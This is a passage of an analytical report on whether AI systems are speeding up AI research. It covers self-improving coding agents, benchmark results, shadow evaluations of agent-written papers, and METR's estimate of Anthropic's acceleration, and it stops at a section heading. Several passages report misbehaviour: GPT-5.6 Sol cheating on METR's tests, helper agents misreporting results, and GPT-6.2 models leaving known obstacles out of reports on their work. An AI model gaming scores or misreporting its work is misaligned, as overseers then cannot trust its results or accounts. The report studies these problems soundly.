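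Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, provides better evidence of an unused gain. The best agent far surpassed Aider, a popular human-built agent whose developers had tested it on Polyglot for over a year. However, the system selected this agent partly by luck. The agent scored 38% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both.

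The gains carried over unevenly to other models and benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. A developer who had tested it only with the original scaffold would have thought it no better than its predecessor. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot, using OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements generalise, which seems too optimistic for the Polyglot result. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, while the one from Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

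Another version of the system, in which the original agent wrote every change, tested whether the improved agents were better at making improvements. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain required no self-improvement. The other 11 points, and a similar gap of 10 points on Polyglot, suggest that better coding agents are also better at improving agents. The share of new agents that could still edit code points the same way, at 51% in the full system and 33% when the original agent wrote every change. But the full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench, so some of its advantage may have come from spending more.

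The archive mattered even more. When each agent could build only on the latest working version, the score reached 23%, because one bad change held back everything after it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform. That is closer to what recursive self-improvement needs, since an agent can be good at fixing bugs and still produce weak descendants.

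### Can an agent improve a good research agent?

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, which makes a research agent called AIDE, built AIDE², a system that runs one propose-and-test loop inside another. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for a task, such as training a model, within a fixed spending limit. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions score better on data that the inner agent never saw. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system tested and rejected had raised the score on the data the inner agent could see, so they would have looked like progress without the hidden data.

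The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner one used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs also made progress, but accepted only two and four rewrites.

Much of the redesign concerned how the agent uses its budget. The original agent included its entire history in every request to the model, while the final one sends a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's requests were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same budget could pay for more attempts. The final agent also switches between five general strategies, which makes it less likely to keep refining a solution that has stopped improving.

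Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search had not used. Higher scores are better on all four, and the ranges are one standard error.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
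| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The gains over the original agent clearly carried over to new tasks. But the human-built agent is a better baseline for judging the overhang, and the results against it are mixed. The final agent beat it easily on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there because it did no better than the original. The two scored about the same on FML-Bench, where the human-built agent had outscored six others, including autoresearch. The final agent's lead on MLE-Bench is small enough to be noise. The weather result is striking, but it comes from three runs on a single task. The overhang seems to have been large on some unfamiliar problems and small or absent where Weco's human-built agent was already strong.

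A good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original scaffold. But 48 of the original scaffold's runs at this budget ended early because its requests grew too long for the model to process, so part of the advantage came from fixing a basic flaw. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

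Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. In the eight-day run, however, Weco's human-built agent, not the improved agents, did all the editing.

In a separate experiment, which they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues compared the best agent from the first 50 rounds with the human-built agent, using each as the editor for three runs of 50 rounds. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got near its final score in about 20 rounds instead of 40, which would be a big advantage if it were real. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and they say a decisive test would cost too much.

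### Would repeated sampling do as well?

A much simpler way to get more out of a model is to ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer. The AIDE² experiments don't include this method as a comparison. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares it with several evolutionary systems. The paper also tests a slightly more complex method that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

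One comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the richer method matched or beat it on six. The richer method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. On ten programming-contest problems, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, the richer method beat an earlier version of AIDE in six, but plain sampling beat it in only two. Complicated systems therefore often add little over simple methods, although they sometimes do better.

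Searches for better scaffolds did even worse. Gideoni and colleagues used three search methods, including repeated sampling, to design scaffolds for a small model that answers competition maths questions. All three methods chose scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. None beat asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The methods had tested each candidate on so few questions that they mostly selected scaffolds that had scored well by chance. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more thoroughly, repeated sampling found a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

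*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes part of this. It argues that the simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the areas tested, and that they do worse in the three areas it examines. But the alternative it proposes is also simple, and reportedly beats repeated sampling and evolution. Both sides therefore doubt that elaborate methods are necessary.

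*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that, on mathematical problems, taking one program from the middle of a run and tuning its numerical settings by a standard method often matched or beat the run's final result. This suggests that much of the later search may be redundant because the language model had contributed the program's structure early on, and much of what followed was tuning.

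How people set up the problem can matter far more than the search method. For one of the nine mathematical problems, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem themselves so that programs could explore a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, every method they tried reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

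This makes it less likely that a cleverer search algorithm would unlock a large overhang. If asking a model many times works nearly as well, any company with enough computing power can already get most of that gain. More may come from better problems and better scoring, which these systems currently take as given. If models learned to set up problems as well as experts do, existing simple search methods could suddenly become much more productive.

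### Training data and weights

AI systems can also prepare training material for other models. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), by researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes a pipeline that turns public datasets and old machine-learning competitions into practice tasks. For each competition, software writes one script to divide the data and another to mark answers. It then runs both scripts and has a limited number of attempts to fix any errors. A language model rejects tasks with trivial solutions, leaked answers or poor data. The resulting set has 5,758 tasks, including some chosen by hand. The company employee at the CSET workshop did similar work on a smaller scale when he generated a thousand environments.

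The researchers used these tasks to train an existing open model with 35 billion weights to draft, improve and debug programs, and to combine pairs of them. The model first imitated successful examples, then practised with rewards for programs that scored well. The researchers tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of MLE-Bench, and removed competitions that overlapped with the benchmark from the training tasks. Each test task got 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

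With the same scaffold, training raised the model's medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6%. An enhanced scaffold raised it further to 71.2%, above GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own coding tool and close to the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Training produced a different model, so the 21-point training gain doesn't count as a fixed-model gain. It is still relevant to an overhang because the original model was already available for this kind of training. But the headline comparisons don't separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the training method.

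Both kinds of improvement carried over to NatureBench Lite, a benchmark not used in training, where the researchers' scaffold helped more than training the model did. Switching the original model to that scaffold raised the share of tasks on which it matched the best published results from 20% to 50%. Training the model raised the share further, to 70%.

The trained model is better at machine-learning engineering, the kind of work that produced it, so it is a plausible candidate for building its own successor. But people designed its tasks, training and scaffold. The paper presents the work as a step towards recursive self-improvement.

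Other systems change a model's weights while it is still working on a problem. EvoTune alternates between searching for better programs and training the model on the results. TTT-Discover, from 2026, also updates the model with experience from its current search. In both, the model learns from its own attempts through a training procedure that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues hoped that a future version of the Darwin Gödel Machine would rewrite its own training script, but they left this out because training large models is so expensive.

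Updating a model's weights to solve a single problem may not be worthwhile. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* reports that adding this kind of learning to its simple search was an unnecessary complication. That result is little evidence about lasting training on thousands of tasks, because a model can reuse the skills it learns that way but may have no further use for what it learns from solving one problem.

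### Where easy gains may remain

Most of these experiments chose work that a computer can score quickly. A lot of model development is less tidy, and some of it has probably gone undone because people never had the time. Several kinds of work look promising:

- **Finding bugs in training code.** Models often learn reasonably well despite mistakes in the software that trains them, so a bug can waste computing power for months without anyone noticing.
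- **Building tools for researchers.** An agent can write a program that shows what is going wrong in a training run, or turn a rough idea into a small experiment. Even a model with poor research judgement can help in this way.
- **Cleaning and ordering data.** Nobody can read all the text that goes into a large model. A small model could mark each document for quality and difficulty, which would let developers remove junk and teach easier material first.
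- **Searching for forgotten ideas.** Researchers don't know every old paper, or every experiment that a colleague abandoned. A model could search through both.
- **Designing hardware.** AI already helps with the layout of some chips, but it could also work on networks, cooling and the scheduling of jobs in data centres.

Models may have become useful for several of these jobs at about the same time. For any one job, a weak model is no help, a somewhat better one suddenly helps a lot, and eventually the easy improvements run out. If models start to help with many jobs at once, progress could speed up considerably, even though each job contributes only a little. Models will probably become useful for generating research ideas later, because testing ideas takes a lot of resources and researchers already have more than they can test.

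It would take about 70 separate savings the size of AlphaEvolve's 1% to halve a model's training time. They could not all come from kernels like the one in Gemini, which took up only about 5% of training time to begin with. But savings could also be sought in bugs, data and scheduling, and an agent that needs days where an expert needs weeks can investigate many more possibilities. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a leading company has 70 such savings left to find.

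## How well do AI agents do machine-learning research in tests?

AI agents now beat skilled people on many research tasks that a computer can score, but they do badly on open research questions, where nobody can write the scoring program in advance. Models of the same generation produce both results. The weak results point to an overhang if the agents already have the ability they need and people use it badly, because a better scaffold or better supervision could then improve the results quickly. If the agents lack that ability, developers need a better model.

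### The first benchmarks

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets seven research-engineering problems, such as writing a faster kernel or fine-tuning a small language model. METR, which built the benchmark, recorded 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high. The agents found the easy improvements quickly but gained much less than the experts from extra time.

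*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. Each competition has a leaderboard of human results to compare the agents against. OpenAI's o1-preview, using the AIDE scaffold, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding. An agent gets a recent conference paper and has to reproduce its main results without the original code. A language model then marks the work against a detailed checklist that the paper's authors helped to write. The best agent at launch averaged 21%. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 reached 27%.

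Scores on tests like these have risen a lot since. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published results, with the code and data supplied. Scores on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses Claude in its own research. On MLE-Bench Lite, the small open model in *Frontis-MA1* had a 71% medal rate and placed ahead of roughly 81% of human entrants on average. The Lite version keeps the easier competitions, so this result isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's 16.9% on the full set, but easier competitions can't explain such a large improvement.

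Companies also replace tests that become too easy for their models or turn out to have flaws. The four self-improvement tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, from December 2025, included PaperBench and MLE-Bench. Eleven months later, OpenAI based its rating of a much stronger model on a revised MLE-Bench and four other tests, none of which was PaperBench.

### Faster training code

Anthropic gives every new model the same task, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

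The human figure is the time it takes to reach a modest target, so an expert with a month might get much further. The 52-fold speedup also depends on the starting code. Code that can run 52 times faster must have been very inefficient, and no company trains its best models on code like that. On better starting code, autoresearch saved only 11% of training time, and AlphaEvolve saved only 1%.

The improvement between models on a fixed task is harder to dismiss. Opus 4 did a little worse than a person does in a working day, and eleven months later the newest model achieved 13 times the person's result. But this gain came with new models, and only the part that Opus 4 could have achieved with a better scaffold would count towards an overhang. Anthropic's figures don't show how large that part is.

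When a test has a clear score, an agent can also raise it by cheating. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, describes METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated. When it counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of about 24, and METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It did conclude that the model does not enable fully automated AI R&D.

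### An alignment problem with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a real problem in AI safety. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study the problem by using a weak model to provide the training signal for a strong one, then measuring how well the strong one performs.

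Each method is scored by how much it closes the gap between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%. In the example, the humans' result would be an accuracy of about 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%.

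The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as long, and they also worked in parallel and shared their findings. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of who is the better researcher, but that may not matter to a company deciding how to spend its money. It can buy another 800 agent-hours whenever it likes, which is easier than hiring another ten people who know the field.

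Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project and says people's only meaningful role was choosing the direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list the same experiment among tasks that a program can verify. Both descriptions are partly right. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, which RE-Bench hardly requires. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so after each experiment the agents could see how much of the gap they had closed, a measure researchers rarely have. Anthropic also acknowledges that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a high score on a small version of a problem means much less if the method fails on the large one.

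Anthropic has tried to test separately how well models choose experiments. It picked 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers took a wrong turn while working with Claude on a real investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

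Those percentages don't show that the models matched researchers and then overtook them, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a mistake. Almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being better, and Anthropic itself says the comparison isn't like-for-like. A fairer test would include moments when the researcher was right, to measure how often the model would have led them astray. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still informative because the moments stayed the same, although the judge was from the same family of models and might share their biases.

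### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research that has no automatic score. One existing approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers which papers are AI-written. Three manuscripts by the AI Scientist-v2 system went through blind review at an ICLR workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A major language-processing conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, which had some human help in preparing and defending it.

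Acceptance is a noisy signal, though. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce any acceptances without disclosing the rejections. If a developer submits 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of getting in, the chance of at least one acceptance is 88%.

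Kirgis and colleagues therefore devised what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They ran this on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about building an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models give no warning when new data differ from the examples they were given, and the alarm had to go off only when the difference made the predictions worse.

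Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for graphics processors, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. It could delegate work to other agents, check its remaining time and money, and request reviews from a separate agent that saw only the finished PDF. The researchers gave it no instructions specific to either question.

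The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the table paper a 1. Both reviewers complained of poorly motivated data and experiments, a lack of new contributions and almost unreadable prose.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines, used hundreds of hours of GPU time and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, though people had to patch one bug in the scaffold. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They were also interested in one paper's minor finding that training a model on the style of harmful answers alone did not make it misbehave more widely.

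### How the agents failed

The agents went wrong when their first ideas failed. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it after a disappointing result. It then did the same with the next one, so it always ended up with the weakest. The agent on the table problem rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained. It concluded that no alarm of the requested kind could exist, but a few failed attempts are far from enough to show this.

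Kirgis and colleagues had seen this habit in pilot runs, so they told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The instruction made little difference. The agent on the personality problem planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Feedback didn't help much either. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the data was hand-picked. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them about equally. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until their papers were honest but contained very little of substance. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

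Both agents also finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both papers broke the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are bad at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text written by people, who can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

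They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. This differs surprisingly from METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because this task had no scoring program that an agent could exploit to raise its score.

### How much can two papers show?

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The collaborators' median estimate beforehand was a 30% chance of a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. If each attempt independently had that chance, both would fail about half the time. Even at a 75% success rate, both would fail one time in sixteen.

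The logs are stronger evidence than the count because the same mistakes recurred. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, which restarted the model with a fresh review whenever it stopped early. The agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset of the right kind, which the first agent had largely done without. But it still ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and submitted a badly formatted draft.

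The human reviewers may have been harsh because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had their own preferred answers. The AI reviewers had neither problem and also rejected the drafts, except for one lenient tool that reviewed early versions favorably. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation, and they plan to repeat the exercise with more papers.

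The tests also did not use the best AI available, because Anthropic's restrictions on the stronger Fable 5 led the researchers to use Opus 4.8. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts on one problem and five on the other, and each restart erased some of what the agent had in memory. The agents also had six days, much less than the months the human authors took. Still, more time would probably not have helped agents that left most of their budget unused.

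### OpenAI's "High" rating

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable model with a published self-improvement rating, is newer than any model in the shadow evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, rated no model in that family at the company's High level for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that Astra meets the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at that level, which does not rule out earlier unreleased ones.

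OpenAI defines these levels in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated High for self-improvement if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research, shown by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a sustained fivefold speed-up in progress between model generations.

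Mowshowitz describes the five tests behind the rating:

- **Internal Research Debugging** gives the model code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and asks for the cause.
- **KernelGen 1P** asks for a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output.
- **NanoGPT** measures how far the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
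- **PostTrainBench Lite** asks it to improve an already trained model at a given task, with a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- **MLE-Bench Revised** has it train models on competition data and ranks the results against reference solutions.

All five have a definite answer or a number to improve, so the rating doesn't conflict with the shadow evaluations. A mid-career research engineer gets difficult experiments to work, and Opus 4.8 was already doing much of that. But the tests don't match the definition, which concerns uplift. A model could do well on every test while its users spend the time they save checking its work. Measuring uplift directly would take a trial that compares researchers with and without the model.

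Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. He calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and sees it as an example of how quickly a model can go from unhelpful to very helpful at a task. Some other scores fell, and he wants OpenAI to be more curious about why. A threshold can also give two fairly similar models different labels. Mowshowitz notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, despite substantial differences on several other tests.

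In the card's alignment tests, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to report on their work without mentioning obstacles they knew about. This does little harm when the result is the speed of a kernel, because anyone can time it. It matters more on an open question, where the agent's own account is often the first evidence a researcher has.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks are tidier than the work inside a company. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how its researchers use coding agents. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets the data as showing that time horizons on OpenAI's real research tasks stayed flat from January to July 2026. Anthropic estimates that horizons on standard software tasks have recently doubled roughly every four months, and at that rate they would have almost tripled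 over the same six months.

A flat success rate has at least two plausible explanations. Benchmark tasks may leave out what makes real work difficult, such as unclear goals and code that few people understand, so agents can improve on the benchmarks without getting much better at the work. Or the work people give agents may have become harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running tasks as the year went on. People tend to hand over the easy four-hour jobs first. If they then hand over harder four-hour jobs, the success rate on jobs of that length can stay the same even as the agents improve.

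OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by saving a set of real tasks from January and giving them to each later model, as Anthropic does with its training code. Without that test, Naam's reading is a good reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over fully to real tasks, but it can't establish that the agents' ability didn't improve. The period also ends before GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

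The same data show a division of work that fits the other tests. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Agents took on more implementation and experiments between January and August, while high-level planning remained rare. They often needed help even in their strong areas. Humans intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

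### Missing ability or poor use?

Agents do best when they get quick, accurate feedback after every attempt. They can use it to decide which ideas to keep and when to give up, so they need little judgement of their own. Hard tasks can still suit them. In an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, an OpenClaw agent using an older model built an iOS app and released it without help. That takes a lot of work, but the agent could check at each step whether the app ran. Even tasks described as open-ended can have a clear measure of success. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, and one of its examples is an obscure fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The cause was unknown at the start, but it was easy to see whether the crashes had stopped.

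There is good evidence that people use existing models poorly on scored tasks. *Frontis-MA1* compared its search scaffold with Claude Code and Codex, the general-purpose tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, on MLE-Bench Lite. The search scaffold did better with all four frontier models tested. A company that uses the standard tools for this kind of work is therefore probably getting less from its models than it could, although a leading developer may well have better tools in-house.

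Whether there is an overhang is less clear for open questions. Kirgis and colleagues use the term "scaffold overhang" for an ability that stays hidden because of a broken tool or a missing instruction, and some of their results seem to fit that description. Opus 4.8 did visibly worse in pilot runs with its reasoning turned off, so a test with that setting would have underrated it. Stopping early is also easy to fix. On PostTrainBench, the testers prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought a poor scaffold might explain a failed run.

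But most of the obvious repairs didn't work. The agents ignored instructions to explore for longer. They could have started afresh with a new helper agent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but rarely did. When the second scaffold kept the model from stopping early, the model wasted its budget in another way. Kirgis and colleagues also had Fable 5 rewrite their scaffold based on the pilot logs. It made sweeping changes in response to single incidents, the same mistake the agents made in their research. (Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 may have affected this, so it is weak evidence.) The experiments suggest that current models lack something that people have when a project goes wrong. Epoch AI found something similar in a board-game test, where several frontier models could keep notes on what they had learned but still played no better after 30 games.

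The AI reviewers are the most promising place to look for unused ability. They consistently rejected bad papers, and if they can also recognise good ones, a developer could have an agent write 50 papers and keep the best, or train a model on the reviewers' verdicts. Open research would then become more like the scored tasks that agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the reviewers have this skill, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Someone could test this at little cost by giving the same reviewers the human-written papers, mixed with others of known quality, and checking whether the better papers score higher.

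A shadow evaluation also removes the help that agents normally get. At a company, a researcher might check the results each evening, notice that the agent had abandoned a good idea after one tiny experiment, and tell it to try again with real data. That takes a few minutes, and the agents could already do nearly everything else. If a few such corrections a week could turn a rejected paper into an acceptable one, today's models could do far more research with this help than alone, despite lacking judgement. Nobody has yet tested this on the same questions.

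How much this matters depends on how much of AI development resembles the research in a NeurIPS paper. Anthropic argues that major new ideas come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work its agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If open-ended research is a small part of the work, agents that can't write a good paper could still speed up most of the rest, at least until the open-ended part limits overall progress.

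## How much is AI speeding up the companies that build it?

In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did a year or two ago, and that AI probably explains most of the increase. A rough calculation from METR's figures suggests that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is a large effect, but far smaller than the one Anthropic's staff report in surveys. OpenAI and Google have made claims about their own progress, but these are hard to compare with METR's figures.

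### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

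The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmarks. METR had scores for models that Anthropic had never released, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that dating each model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

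METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

METR concludes overall that Anthropic is improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. This conclusion also draws on interviews and non-public evidence, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. METR adds that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Some accounts made this sound more exact than it is. Infobae reported that the real figure could lie between 1.3 and 3, and Mowshowitz shortened the range to a confidence interval. METR attached no probability to either number, and its only confidence interval is for the benchmark trend.

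Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were unsure how to fit it together. METR's judgement therefore deserves some weight beyond the benchmark data, but outsiders can't tell how much.

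### How solid is the 1.9?

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

An index is sensitive to that assumption because test scores have no natural unit. Suppose one model raises the best score on a test from 50% to 75%, and a later model raises the best score on another test from 90% to 95%. In percentage points, the second step is a fifth as large as the first. On a logarithmic scale of odds, it is about two-thirds as large, because the odds of success rose from 1:1 to 3:1 in the first case and from 9:1 to 19:1 in the second. An index based on percentage points will therefore show much less recent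 progress than one based on log odds. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks, as Anthropic's models increasingly do on the company's own benchmarks.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was already improving, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor measure and 1.9 more believable.

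METR also considered whether Anthropic's faster progress was a single jump. If a company usually gains 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds an extra 8, its progress would seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.8 that year, then return to 10 points the next. The newest unreleased models make this explanation less likely, because they kept up the faster pace after the jump.

A slow reference period is harder to rule out. Anthropic made relatively slow progress before late 2025, so part of the increase may be a return to a normal pace. METR says it could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

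The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, probably by a factor of about 2, though 1.4 would fit the published data nearly as well. This estimate is for tasks that a computer or another model can grade. In shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, models of the same generation were weak at research that can't be graded automatically, so Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly at such research.

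### How much of the increase comes from AI?

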